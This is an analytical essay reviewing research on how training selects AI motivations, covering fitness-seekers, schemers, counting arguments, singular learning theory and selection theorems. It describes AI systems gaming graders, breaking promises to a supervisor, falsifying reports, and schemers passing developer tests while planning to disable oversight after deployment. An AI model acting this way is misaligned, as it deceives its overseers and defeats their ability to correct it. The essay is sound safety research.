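A larger difficulty is that influences don't add up like shares of a whole. Suppose two patterns both push an agent to go right, each adding 5 to the logarithm of the odds. Removing one lowers the probability of going right only from 0.99995 to 0.993, so each has an influence of about 0.006. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, so the pair has an influence of 0.69. The Price equation needs shares that add up to one, and these influences don't, so the footnote measures a pattern's strength but doesn't define a population in which patterns hold shares.

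### Reading fitness off a causal graph

Mallen defines a motivation by what it favours. An X-seeker is a cognitive pattern that favours actions it believes will lead to X, where X could be correct code, a high score or control of a company. To find out how fit an X-seeker is, he places X on a graph whose nodes are outcomes that the AI's actions can bring about, with arrows from causes to effects. For a coding agent, the main path looks like this in simplified form:

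the agent writes some code → the code passes the tests → the grader gives a high score → the agent gets reward → training strengthens the patterns behind those actions → the patterns have influence in deployment → the AI gains long-term power

The procedure has three steps. The first is to find where X belongs on the graph. The second is to work out what an AI that competently seeks X would do in training. The third is to follow the arrows from those actions to influence in deployment, and compare the result with the results for rival motivations.

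Suppose an agent trains on 100 tasks. In 10 of them, the tests contain a mistake, so correct code fails and only special-cased code passes. The agent can see the tests in 30 tasks, including those 10.

| What the agent seeks | Place on the graph | Tasks rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code for the user | Before reward | 90 |
| Special-casing of every visible test | Before reward | 30 |
| Correct code, except where the test is faulty | Before reward | 100 |
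| Reward | At reward | 100 |
| Long-term power, by way of deployment | After deployment | 100 |

An agent that wants only to give the user correct code, as its developers intended, ranks fourth. If it receives a reward of 0.9 and a competitor receives 1, then under replicator dynamics the odds against it grow by a factor of about 1.1 with each step of size one, and by a factor of a thousand after 70 steps. Intended motivations fall behind like this whenever the grader rewards something the developers did not want.

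Developers can narrow the gap by improving the tests or by using inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly permit or request the unwanted shortcut. An agent that special-cases a test is then following instructions, so the intended motivation earns nearly as much reward as any other.

### Three kinds of motivation that tie

Mallen sorts the maximally fit motivations into three kinds, matching the last three rows of the table. Kludges are mixtures of narrow motivations that together produce the best-rewarded behaviour, although none of them is about being selected. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the graph, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after deployment, usually power for some long-term goal, and seek influence as a means to it. Almost any long-term goal can give a schemer reason to seek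 influence.

If there is a single best way to behave in training, schemers, reward-seekers and kludges all behave that way, and the differences appear later. Once deployed, a schemer may try to disable oversight or influence how developers train the next model. A capable reward-seeker will look for new ways to get reward as they become available. A kludge is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan well, because training fitted its parts to familiar tasks.

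Fitness-seekers also differ in what they seek, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explained in January 2026. A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants a high reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another fitness-seeker might care only about the return on a single action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less. When a language model gets one reward at the end of an episode, as is often the case, the return on every action equals the episode's reward, and the two motivations produce the same behaviour. But taking over a reward system would probably require many coordinated actions, and a pattern that cares only about its own action has less reason to cooperate.

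A third kind of fitness-seeker aims to be the pattern that controls the AI's behaviour in deployment, whether or not that requires seeking reward. It can be slightly fitter than a reward-seeker. Common training methods limit how much one update can change an action's probability, typically to about 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher reward doesn't increase a pattern's influence further, so a pattern that takes large risks for an extremely high reward can end up with less influence than one that seeks influence directly.

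### How developers' tests change the ranking

Developers test a model before releasing it, and if they find something wrong, they change the training and try again. This adds a second round of selection, in which a motivation must survive the tests as well as earn reward.

Redwood Research considers reward-seekers fairly easy to catch. One method is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the AI control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows its developers may then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would behave well so that it gets deployed. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and developers who train against bad results may only teach it to stop believing such offers.

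A hypothetical example illustrates the effect on the ranking. Suppose 100 candidate models include 30 with the intended motivation, 60 reward-seekers and 10 schemers. A test exposes 54 of the reward-seekers and none of the schemers, and the developers discard the exposed models. Among the 46 that remain, the share with the intended motivation rises from 30% to 65%, but the share of schemers also rises, from 10% to 22%. There are still three models with the intended motivation for every schemer, because the test doesn't distinguish between them.

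Discarding models in this way helps as long as training produces enough good ones. If good models are rare, developers may train against the warning signs, which favours patterns that avoid showing them. Redwood Research therefore expects that repeated correction could replace noticeable reward-seekers with influence-seekers, schemers or reward-seekers that hide. Leaving the tests out of training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a developer who keeps changing the training until the tests look good is still selecting models by their test results. Competition makes it harder to stop doing this, because the alternatives are to deploy a visibly misaligned model or to fall behind.

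### Where the model stops being quantitative

Mallen grants that his definition of motivation can describe any behaviour. For example, an agent that always writes strings with double quotes can count as a seeker of double quotes. Attributing a motivation to an agent therefore has no predictive value until someone restricts what an agent can be said to seek. Utility functions have a similar problem, since one can be fitted to any behaviour after the fact.

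The graph also has no numbers on its arrows. The table above has a column of rewards only because the example stipulates how many tests are faulty. A developer could estimate such figures by prompting a model to act on each motivation and recording the reward it receives. But a model that imitates a motivation on request may lack skills it would have acquired if it had trained with that motivation.

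Even with perfect figures, fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would remain tied. To break the tie, Mallen relies on implicit priors, which are everything apart from selection on behaviour that makes some motivations likelier than others. Simplicity counts in favour of fitness-seekers and schemers. Each has a single goal that applies in every context, so training may reinforce it more often than any one part of a kludge. Another consideration counts against schemers, which need extra reasoning to connect good behaviour now to a distant goal. If training never makes use of that goal, the reasoning may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. Counting arguments favour schemers, because so many goals would lead to scheming.

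Nobody has compared these considerations on a common scale. They matter a great deal because when selection favours two motivations equally, it preserves or widens whatever lead one of them starts with, as with the two goals in CoinRun.

The model leaves out some causes of motivation. One is path dependence, in which the result depends on the order of events as well as on which behaviour is fittest. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this with "rich-get-richer" dynamics, where the solution an AI learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. Training does not reinforce a pattern the AI never tries, even if that pattern would be fitter than all the others.

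The model also omits reflection and continual learning. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen called reflection the most important omission and said it might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. An AI that thinks about its goals may revise them without being rewarded for doing so. He compared this to human culture, which explains much of what people want even though they don't inherit it genetically. He expects AI motivations to keep changing in deployment, especially once AIs have better memory, learn while in use and communicate more effectively with one another.

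*Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to think that reflection would change a fitness-seeker in particular. First, if the AI also has a weak long-term goal, it has more reason to preserve that goal than a short-term one. Second, concepts such as "reward" may stop making sense to an AI that could control the whole reward process. In the Price equation, these changes belong to transmission, which the behavioural selection model leaves almost entirely unspecified.

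Mallen argues that a model can be useful even if it only ranks possibilities. When an AI special-cases its tests, developers need to know whether it is a kludge, a reward-seeker or a schemer, because the dangers are so different. They can use the model to identify these as the main candidates and to understand why good behaviour in training is weak evidence against any of them. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a guide to research, but the model doesn't provide odds, and a developer deciding whether to release an AI would need at least rough ones.

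### A toy model with equations

*Physics of RL*, a forum essay of March 2026, turns part of the behavioural selection model into equations. Its subject is when training favours reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without any thought of it. Suppose each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking reasoning or does not. Let p be the probability that it does, x the average reward of attempts with such reasoning, and y the average reward of attempts without it. The expected reward is then

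J = p·x + (1 − p)·y

The essay calls x the reward-seeking skill. It calls y the local skill, because habits learned on one kind of task may be useless on another. The difference x − y is the skill gap. If both skills were fixed, p would grow at the rate p(1 − p)(x − y) under replicator dynamics, and reward-seeking would take over whenever the gap was positive.

But both skills improve with practice. Reward-seeking is rare at first, so the local skill gets nearly all the early practice and may close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. On a single kind of task, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a clear advantage while the local skill improves slowly, or by starting level and improving fast enough to pull ahead.

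If reward-seeking reasoning carries over between kinds of task but local skills do not, each added kind of task strengthens reward-seeking on all of them, while each local skill still has to develop separately. This leads to the essay's main hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The essay defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of task types at which reward-seeking dominates after training. The critical diversity forms a nearly straight line when plotted against the initial probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic axes.

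A simplified calculation shows how such a line could arise. Under the ordinary gradient, the probability p of a rare behaviour grows at a rate roughly proportional to p² times the skill gap, so 1/p falls at a steady rate while the gap lasts. Making reward-seeking common takes about 1,000 units of accumulated advantage if p starts at 0.001, and about 10,000 if it starts at 0.0001. If each task type contributes a fixed amount of advantage before its local skill catches up, a tenfold lower starting probability requires ten times as many task types. Under replicator dynamics, the advantage needed would rise only from about 7 to about 9. The form of the law therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the motivations.

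The essay also reports simulations with up to 10,000 task types that differ in starting skills, speed of learning and similarity to one another. Reward-seeking again increased with task diversity, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as local skills do. *Physics of RL* lists several other assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in one way doesn't improve the other way, and that every attempt fits neatly into one of two classes.

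One reader pointed out that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill, so it can't represent reward-seeking that merely builds on local skills and isn't worth the extra effort. The same reader noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Another reader credited the essay with an idea missing from the behavioural selection model, that a motivation may win because its skills are quick to learn, even if it brings little reward at first.

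The essay assumes that training strengthens what earns reward and derives the consequences, so it doesn't test the behavioural selection model. Its contribution is a list of things to measure: the initial probability of reward-seeking, the skill gap, the speed of learning and the amount of transfer. It proposes measuring them in small language models that have first been trained to reason about reward often enough for the effect to show. One could then check whether more diverse training lets reward-seeking win from a lower initial probability.

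### Measuring reward-seeking in a language model

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, take a different approach by measuring reward-seeking itself. They work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Changing those beliefs should therefore change a reward-seeking model's behaviour.

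Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants does not work well. Capable models often suspect that they are being tested, and one chose the user's preference because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as true. In one set of documents, an OpenAI grader rewards code with double quotes.

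The first version of the measurement failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership wanted the law obeyed. Similarly, a model that changes its behaviour after learning the grader's preference could be trying to please the user, if it assumes that the user wants the same thing.

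To rule this out, they set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature and the user prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. Let R₁ be how often the feature appears in the first copy's work, and R₂ how often it appears in the second's. The measure is

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive Δ means the model agrees with the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure informative when a feature is already very common or very rare.

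Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the method give the wrong sign.

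They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The features were matters of style, such as single or double quotes, and the authorities set against the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three rose from early to late in the run. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the gap changed little. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in the documents generally. On two of the four main sets of tasks, however, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

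The effect also appeared in a task that tests honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish the work only by using it. One copy of the model received documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other copy received documents saying the opposite.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
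|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. The large gap therefore arose mainly because learning that the grader rewards honesty made one copy much more honest. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift was 2 points before this training and 15 after. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired some general concern with the grader, not only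 a few tricks.

These findings fit the behavioural selection model, which counts reward-seeking among the fittest motivations, but they don't confirm it. The model counts kludges as equally fit, so it is also consistent with a run in which reward-seeking never increases. The experiment also doesn't separate fitness-seekers from schemers, the most important pair that the model counts as equally fit. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish an AI that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal.

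The result weakens the sceptical argument in a different way, by defining how to measure a motivation and tracking that measurement through a real training run. The data can't show how much of the rise was due to selection, however. That would require knowing which patterns competed inside the network and how much influence each had, but the experiment measures only the model's overall behaviour at four points. It also covers a single run, and the researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not be sure whether the model lacked the trait or the method had failed.

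Research on models' internals comes closer to Mallen's proposed measure of influence. Højmark and colleagues cite a system card, a developer's report on a model's behaviour and risks, in which Anthropic describes suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward on training tasks, so the representation helped cause behaviour that training rewarded. A reader's comment on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's assessment that the effects were "primarily superficial" and mostly concerned habits of style and presentation.

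## Counting possible goals to estimate the chance of scheming

The behavioural selection model leaves schemers tied on reward with AIs that have several other motivations, so reward alone can't give a probability of scheming. The best-known attempt to find one is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from the space will probably be an X. Here the Xs are goals that would lead an AI to scheme, and the draw is a training run.

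### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the counting argument for AIs that pursue goals and understand their own training. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins within an episode. An AI could score well because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants reward. These are all fairly specific goals. A schemer collects coins only to gain power later, so its long-term goal could be almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. On this argument, there are in this sense "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

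The count assumes that scheming is a good strategy. If training keeps changing an AI's goals however well it behaves, or if the AI has little chance of gaining power later, far fewer goals give it a reason to scheme.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on what he calls the strict counting argument, which goes directly from numbers to probabilities by treating training as a random choice in which every individual model is equally likely. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know Bob's taste might spread the probability evenly over cuisines instead of restaurants.

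Training may also be powerful enough to overcome a count that heavily favours schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But training can cancel the ratio only if it favours non-schemers. When both earn the same reward, replicator dynamics leaves the odds unchanged however long training lasts. If planning for the distant future lowers schemers' reward by 0.001 at each step, with a step size of one, cancelling the ratio takes about 69,000 steps.

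Carlsmith is more persuaded by what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids them. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that an AI games its training to get raises for the staff who built it, because that requires one peculiar goal. He describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal, and it doesn't produce a specific probability. He estimates the overall chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI somewhat better than human level that developers train with standard methods. This is a subjective judgement that draws on many considerations besides the count.

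*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) breaks the path to scheming into three factors, and describes whether training produces undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain of them. It gives no numerical estimate of the chance of scheming.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. Their main objection is that the counting argument would also imply, falsely, that neural networks never generalise. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To generalise, it must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything with new inputs. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to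 generalise, so by the logic of the counting argument, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 problems right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions fail on the remaining pairs. The trained network still generalised. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can also represent functions that generalise badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain this result. They deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on new data, and these networks often had weights close to those of networks that generalised.

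Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of 50%. They extend the objection to the hazy counting argument, since there are also many ways to overfit and still do well in training.

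Commenters on the essay replied that the parody is wrong to count functions. Training adjusts weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Suppose programs are 20,000 bits long. A program that memorises the 992 sums needs about 14 bits for each, or roughly 14,000 in all, which leaves 6,000 bits free. If a general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, it leaves 19,000 free. There are then about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ memorising programs and 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ that add correctly, so counting programs predicts generalisation, whereas counting functions predicts overfitting.

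This reply shows that some counts give sensible answers, but it doesn't include a count for scheming. One commenter attempted one, arguing that a specification made of "the goal is" followed by whatever bits come next is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and that most programs of that form would have arbitrary goals. Carlsmith doubts that schemers' specifications are much shorter. He argues that any capable AI needs detailed representations of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer's specification can be shorter only in the part that picks out which concept to use as a goal. He guesses that this advantage is substantially smaller than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

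Another commenter cited CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels corrected most of the failure. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agents learned to seek the coin. A defender of counting replied that the CoinRun agents were incapable of scheming. If an AI can plan, any long-term goal may fit any training level, because the AI can behave well to further that goal. Adding more varied levels would then not rule the goal out.

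### Whether goals are separate things to count

Some philosophers still accept the principle of indifference in a restricted form. Michael Huemer, for example, would apply it only to variables that explain the others. If an AI's goal were a separate component that explained its behaviour, one could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the parody would no longer apply.

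Belrose and Pope therefore also reject goal realism, their name for the view that goals are such components. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuit of a goal. One practical reason they give is that a "goal slot" that could hold any goal would need general machinery for pursuing all of them, while training usually gets better results by fitting the whole network to its task.

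They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not be its goal in any useful sense. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever. It wouldn't blackmail administrators into cancelling all surgery.

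Defenders of the counting argument reply that people's goals explain their actions, as when someone books a flight because they want to visit Lisbon. An AI could have goals of this kind without a separate slot for them. Carlsmith himself attributes the idea of a separate goal slot to "some analyses" of scheming, and allows that a model's goals may be tangled up with its abilities.

Reductionism also leaves much of the original question unanswered. Belrose and Pope argue that if a system behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet, it is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters. But the CoinRun agents behaved well until someone moved the coin. Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which of an AI's learned patterns will gain influence in unfamiliar situations. A reductionist still needs probabilities for those patterns to estimate the chance of scheming, and so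 faces the same choice of how to weight them.

### How the answer depends on the measure

Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so it needs a measure (a rule that gives each set of goals a weight) instead of a count. The measure has a large effect even when the list of goals is finite. Suppose the only possible goals are 1,000 long-term goals that would each make an AI scheme, one reward-seeking goal, and one intended goal, and that all 1,002 earn the same reward.

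| Rule for assigning weight | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for each goal | 99.8% |
| Equal weight for each kind of goal | 33% |
| Weight of 2 to the power of minus description length | 11% |

The last row assumes that each long-term goal takes 20 bits to describe and each of the other two takes 8. The long-term goals together weigh 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00095, and the other two weigh 2 × 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0078. Schemers therefore have about 11% of the total weight.

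This figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the long-term goals took 17 bits each, the probability would be 49%. The choice of programming language could easily change a goal's length by three bits, since a goal that is short in one language may be long in another. The number of goals still matters. There are about a million 20-bit strings, and if half of them encoded long-term goals, the probability of a schemer would be 98%.

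Defining a simple goal as one that training is likely to produce avoids the need to choose a language, but then simplicity can't be evidence for what training will produce. Carlsmith makes this point, as do Belrose and Pope. A useful measure has to be based on facts about training. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns behaviour, and a schemer's goal would stay the same while its behaviour changed.

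### A measure from the geometry of the network

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that depends much less on the choice of language. It studies statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Most of its results concern an idealised Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it after seeing n samples of data.

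The probability of a region of weights depends on how well the weights in it fit the data and on how much room the good ones take up. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per sample at the best point in the region, loss being a measure of error. The number λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity.

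λ comes from the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. With n samples, the learner can't distinguish losses that differ by much less than 1/n, so the relevant volume is proportional to n to the power −λ. Each point in that volume is weighted by about exp(−nL). Multiplying the volume by this factor and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

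For example, suppose a network has one weight, w. If the loss rises as w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long. The flatter solution is simpler in the sense that its weight can be specified less precisely.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to description length. Its code gives a solution a short description if the solution fills a large volume of weights. Sending n samples with this code takes about λ log n more than the shortest possible message. The network's architecture thus replaces the programming language that someone would otherwise have to choose. The researchers also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher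 estimates of λ generally tolerated less compression. When the researchers stored the weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

### When the learner prefers a worse but simpler solution

Suppose region A's loss per sample is 0.0001 lower than region B's, but its λ is 10 higher. A then has an advantage in fit of 0.0001n and an extra complexity penalty of 10 ln n.

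| Samples | A's advantage in fit | A's penalty for complexity | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 138 | B |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 161 | A |

The preference switches at about 1.4 million samples and is strong on either side, because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At a million samples, the difference is 38, which favours B by more than 10¹⁶ to one if we ignore the smaller terms the formula leaves out.

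*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI alignment by supposing that A behaves as its developers intended while B is simpler and misaligned. With too few samples, a learner will end up with B even if A is the best solution on the training data. More data eventually reverses this, so the failure is temporary in this case.

This reversal does not happen when the two regions fit equally well, which may be the case for schemers and well-behaved alternatives. The odds then favour the simpler region by a factor of n to the power of the difference in λ. With a million samples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one. The theory could therefore predict which region is more likely when selection on reward does not distinguish them, but only if λ were known very precisely.

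### From regions of weights to goals

The formula compares regions of weights, and a region need not correspond to a single goal. For example, the training loss of the two-weight network that chose between a coin and the end of a level depends only on a + b, so networks with the same sum form a flat valley, with coin-seekers in one part and end-seekers in another. Every point in the valley has the same L and the same λ, so the two leading terms of the free energy can't separate the goals, and only the initial distribution over weights is left to do so.

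Networks in many separate regions can also pursue the same goal. Finding that goal's probability would mean adding up the weights of all these regions, which requires a test for whether a network pursues the goal.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) bring the theory closer to goals by extending it to reinforcement learning. They replace loss with regret and prove a version of the free energy formula. Their proof requires that no sequence of events, however lucky, can yield more reward than the best policy yields on average from the same starting point. This holds when actions have fixed consequences and the model can represent an optimal policy.

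They then trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a small grid. In some episodes the cheese lay in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Under one setting, training usually went through three stages. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change of stage, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. Across 25 runs, the estimates for the three stages averaged about 28, 126 and 329.

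This matches the prediction that learning moves from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones. It may also explain some goal misgeneralisation, since an agent whose training stopped in the middle stage would appear to want the corner. But Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by comparing the agent's action probabilities with patterns they had defined in advance. Nobody could have inferred from an estimate of 126 that the agent wanted the corner. In the final stage, λ gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, so λ can vary without any visible change of goal.

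*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which introduced the fuller version of this environment, also relied on behaviour. It reports how agents scored on a substitute reward that training never used, in levels where that reward diverged from the intended goal. High scores showed that the agents were still competent but were pursuing the wrong goal.

Real training also differs from the idealised learner in that it follows one path through the weights, in small steps, and may never reach the most probable region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small networks similar to language models learned a regression task. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimate of λ, then ended at a memorised solution with a higher one, much as the Bayesian theory would predict. Elliott and colleagues see their own results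 as similar evidence of a link between real training and Bayesian learning, but describe the exact relationship as an open problem.

The estimates also vary too much between runs to yield odds. In the grid experiment, their standard deviation was about 6 in the first stage, 47 in the second and 85 in the third, while a difference of 1 can change the odds by a factor of a million. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a general policy of acquiring resources might be simpler than a separate policy for each environment, and that training might therefore favour it. Their experiment had no resources to acquire, so they could not compare λ for the two kinds of policy.

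## Selection theorems about the structure of agents

Counting arguments are attempts to weigh the many goals that training could produce. A proof that every agent successful enough to survive selection must have a certain structure would leave fewer possibilities to weigh. In *Selection Theorems* (September 2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for such proofs. A selection theorem, in his sense, describes the kind of agent that natural selection, training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments.

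Wentworth wants these theorems to identify an agent's "type signature", a programming term for the kinds of data a function takes in and returns. Theorists who represent goals as utility functions disagree about the input. Some apply the function to the outcomes of bets, and AI researchers often apply it to states of the world or to whole histories. People's goals seem to concern things they can only infer, such as whether a friend is happy. Wentworth also suspects that a utility function isn't quite the right structure.

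The two raters can't score how much a system wants X until they agree on what kind of thing a want is, so knowing the type signature of a goal would help them. Wentworth expected progress to come from many narrow theorems, each assuming part of the type signature and deriving another part.

### A money pump, and the step to selection

The best-known examples are coherence theorems, which connect consistent preferences with utility functions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents the classic one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

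- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: small changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function except for the zero point and the unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

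The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. A trader offers it a pear for the apple, then a banana for the pear, then an apple for the banana, and collects a cent each time. The agent now has an apple and $9.97. After 333 rounds it has an apple and one cent. Its strategy is dominated, meaning another strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Here, refusing every swap would have left it with the apple and all $10.

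Levine adds that competition may therefore select for agents that behave as if they were maximising something. *Selection Theorems* also moves from "dominated" to "selected against", with the qualification "all else equal". Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor the arithmetic of the money pump proves that step. The step also requires a trader who offers the swaps, a link between money and the number of copies an agent leaves, successors that inherit the agent's preferences, and a rival that avoids the pump without being worse at anything else.

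These conditions determine how strong the selection is. For example, two kinds of trading program might each earn $100 a day and multiply in proportion to what they keep. If the kind with circular preferences loses $3 a day to money pumps, its numbers relative to the other kind halve about every 23 days. If it meets a trader who exploits it only once in a thousand days, the halving takes about 62 years. And if the consistent programs spend a cent a day checking their preferences, they lose more on average than their rivals lose to the occasional pump, so circular preferences become more common.

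Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on *Selection Theorems* that coherence arguments also need a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. An agent might enjoy swapping fruit enough to pay a cent each time, as people pay for fairground rides. It would make the same trades as the exploited agent without losing anything it cared about.

Even where the argument works, it rules out very little. There are six ways to rank three kinds of fruit without ties or circles, and an agent with any of them is safe from this pump. An agent that consistently maximises paperclips is as hard to exploit as one that consistently maximises human welfare. Selection against circular preferences therefore restricts the form of a goal but doesn't favour one consistent goal over another.

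### Goals made of several utilities

The fruit trader's choices depend only on what it holds and what it is offered. Many agents' choices also depend on an internal state, such as a memory. Wentworth reports a different result for these agents, called the subagents argument. Any strategy that no other strategy dominates is Pareto optimal for a set of utilities, meaning that no alternative would raise one of them without lowering another. The agent then resembles a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function.

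For example, suppose an agent judges machine designs by speed and safety, and accepts a change only if it improves one score without lowering the other.

| Design | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| A+ | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

The agent will replace A with A+, but it won't swap B for either of them, or either of them for B. No single utility function fits these choices, because it would have to treat each refusal to swap as a tie. B would then equal both A and A+, making A and A+ equal, although the agent prefers A+. The agent still can't be money-pumped, because every change it accepts raises at least one score and lowers none, so it can never return to an earlier position with a loss. The design it ends up with depends on where it started.

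A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* gives financial markets as an example of a system that is relatively hard to exploit but doesn't fit the assumptions of the coherence theorems. Each trader accepts only deals that suit them, and the market as a whole need not have a consistent ranking of outcomes.

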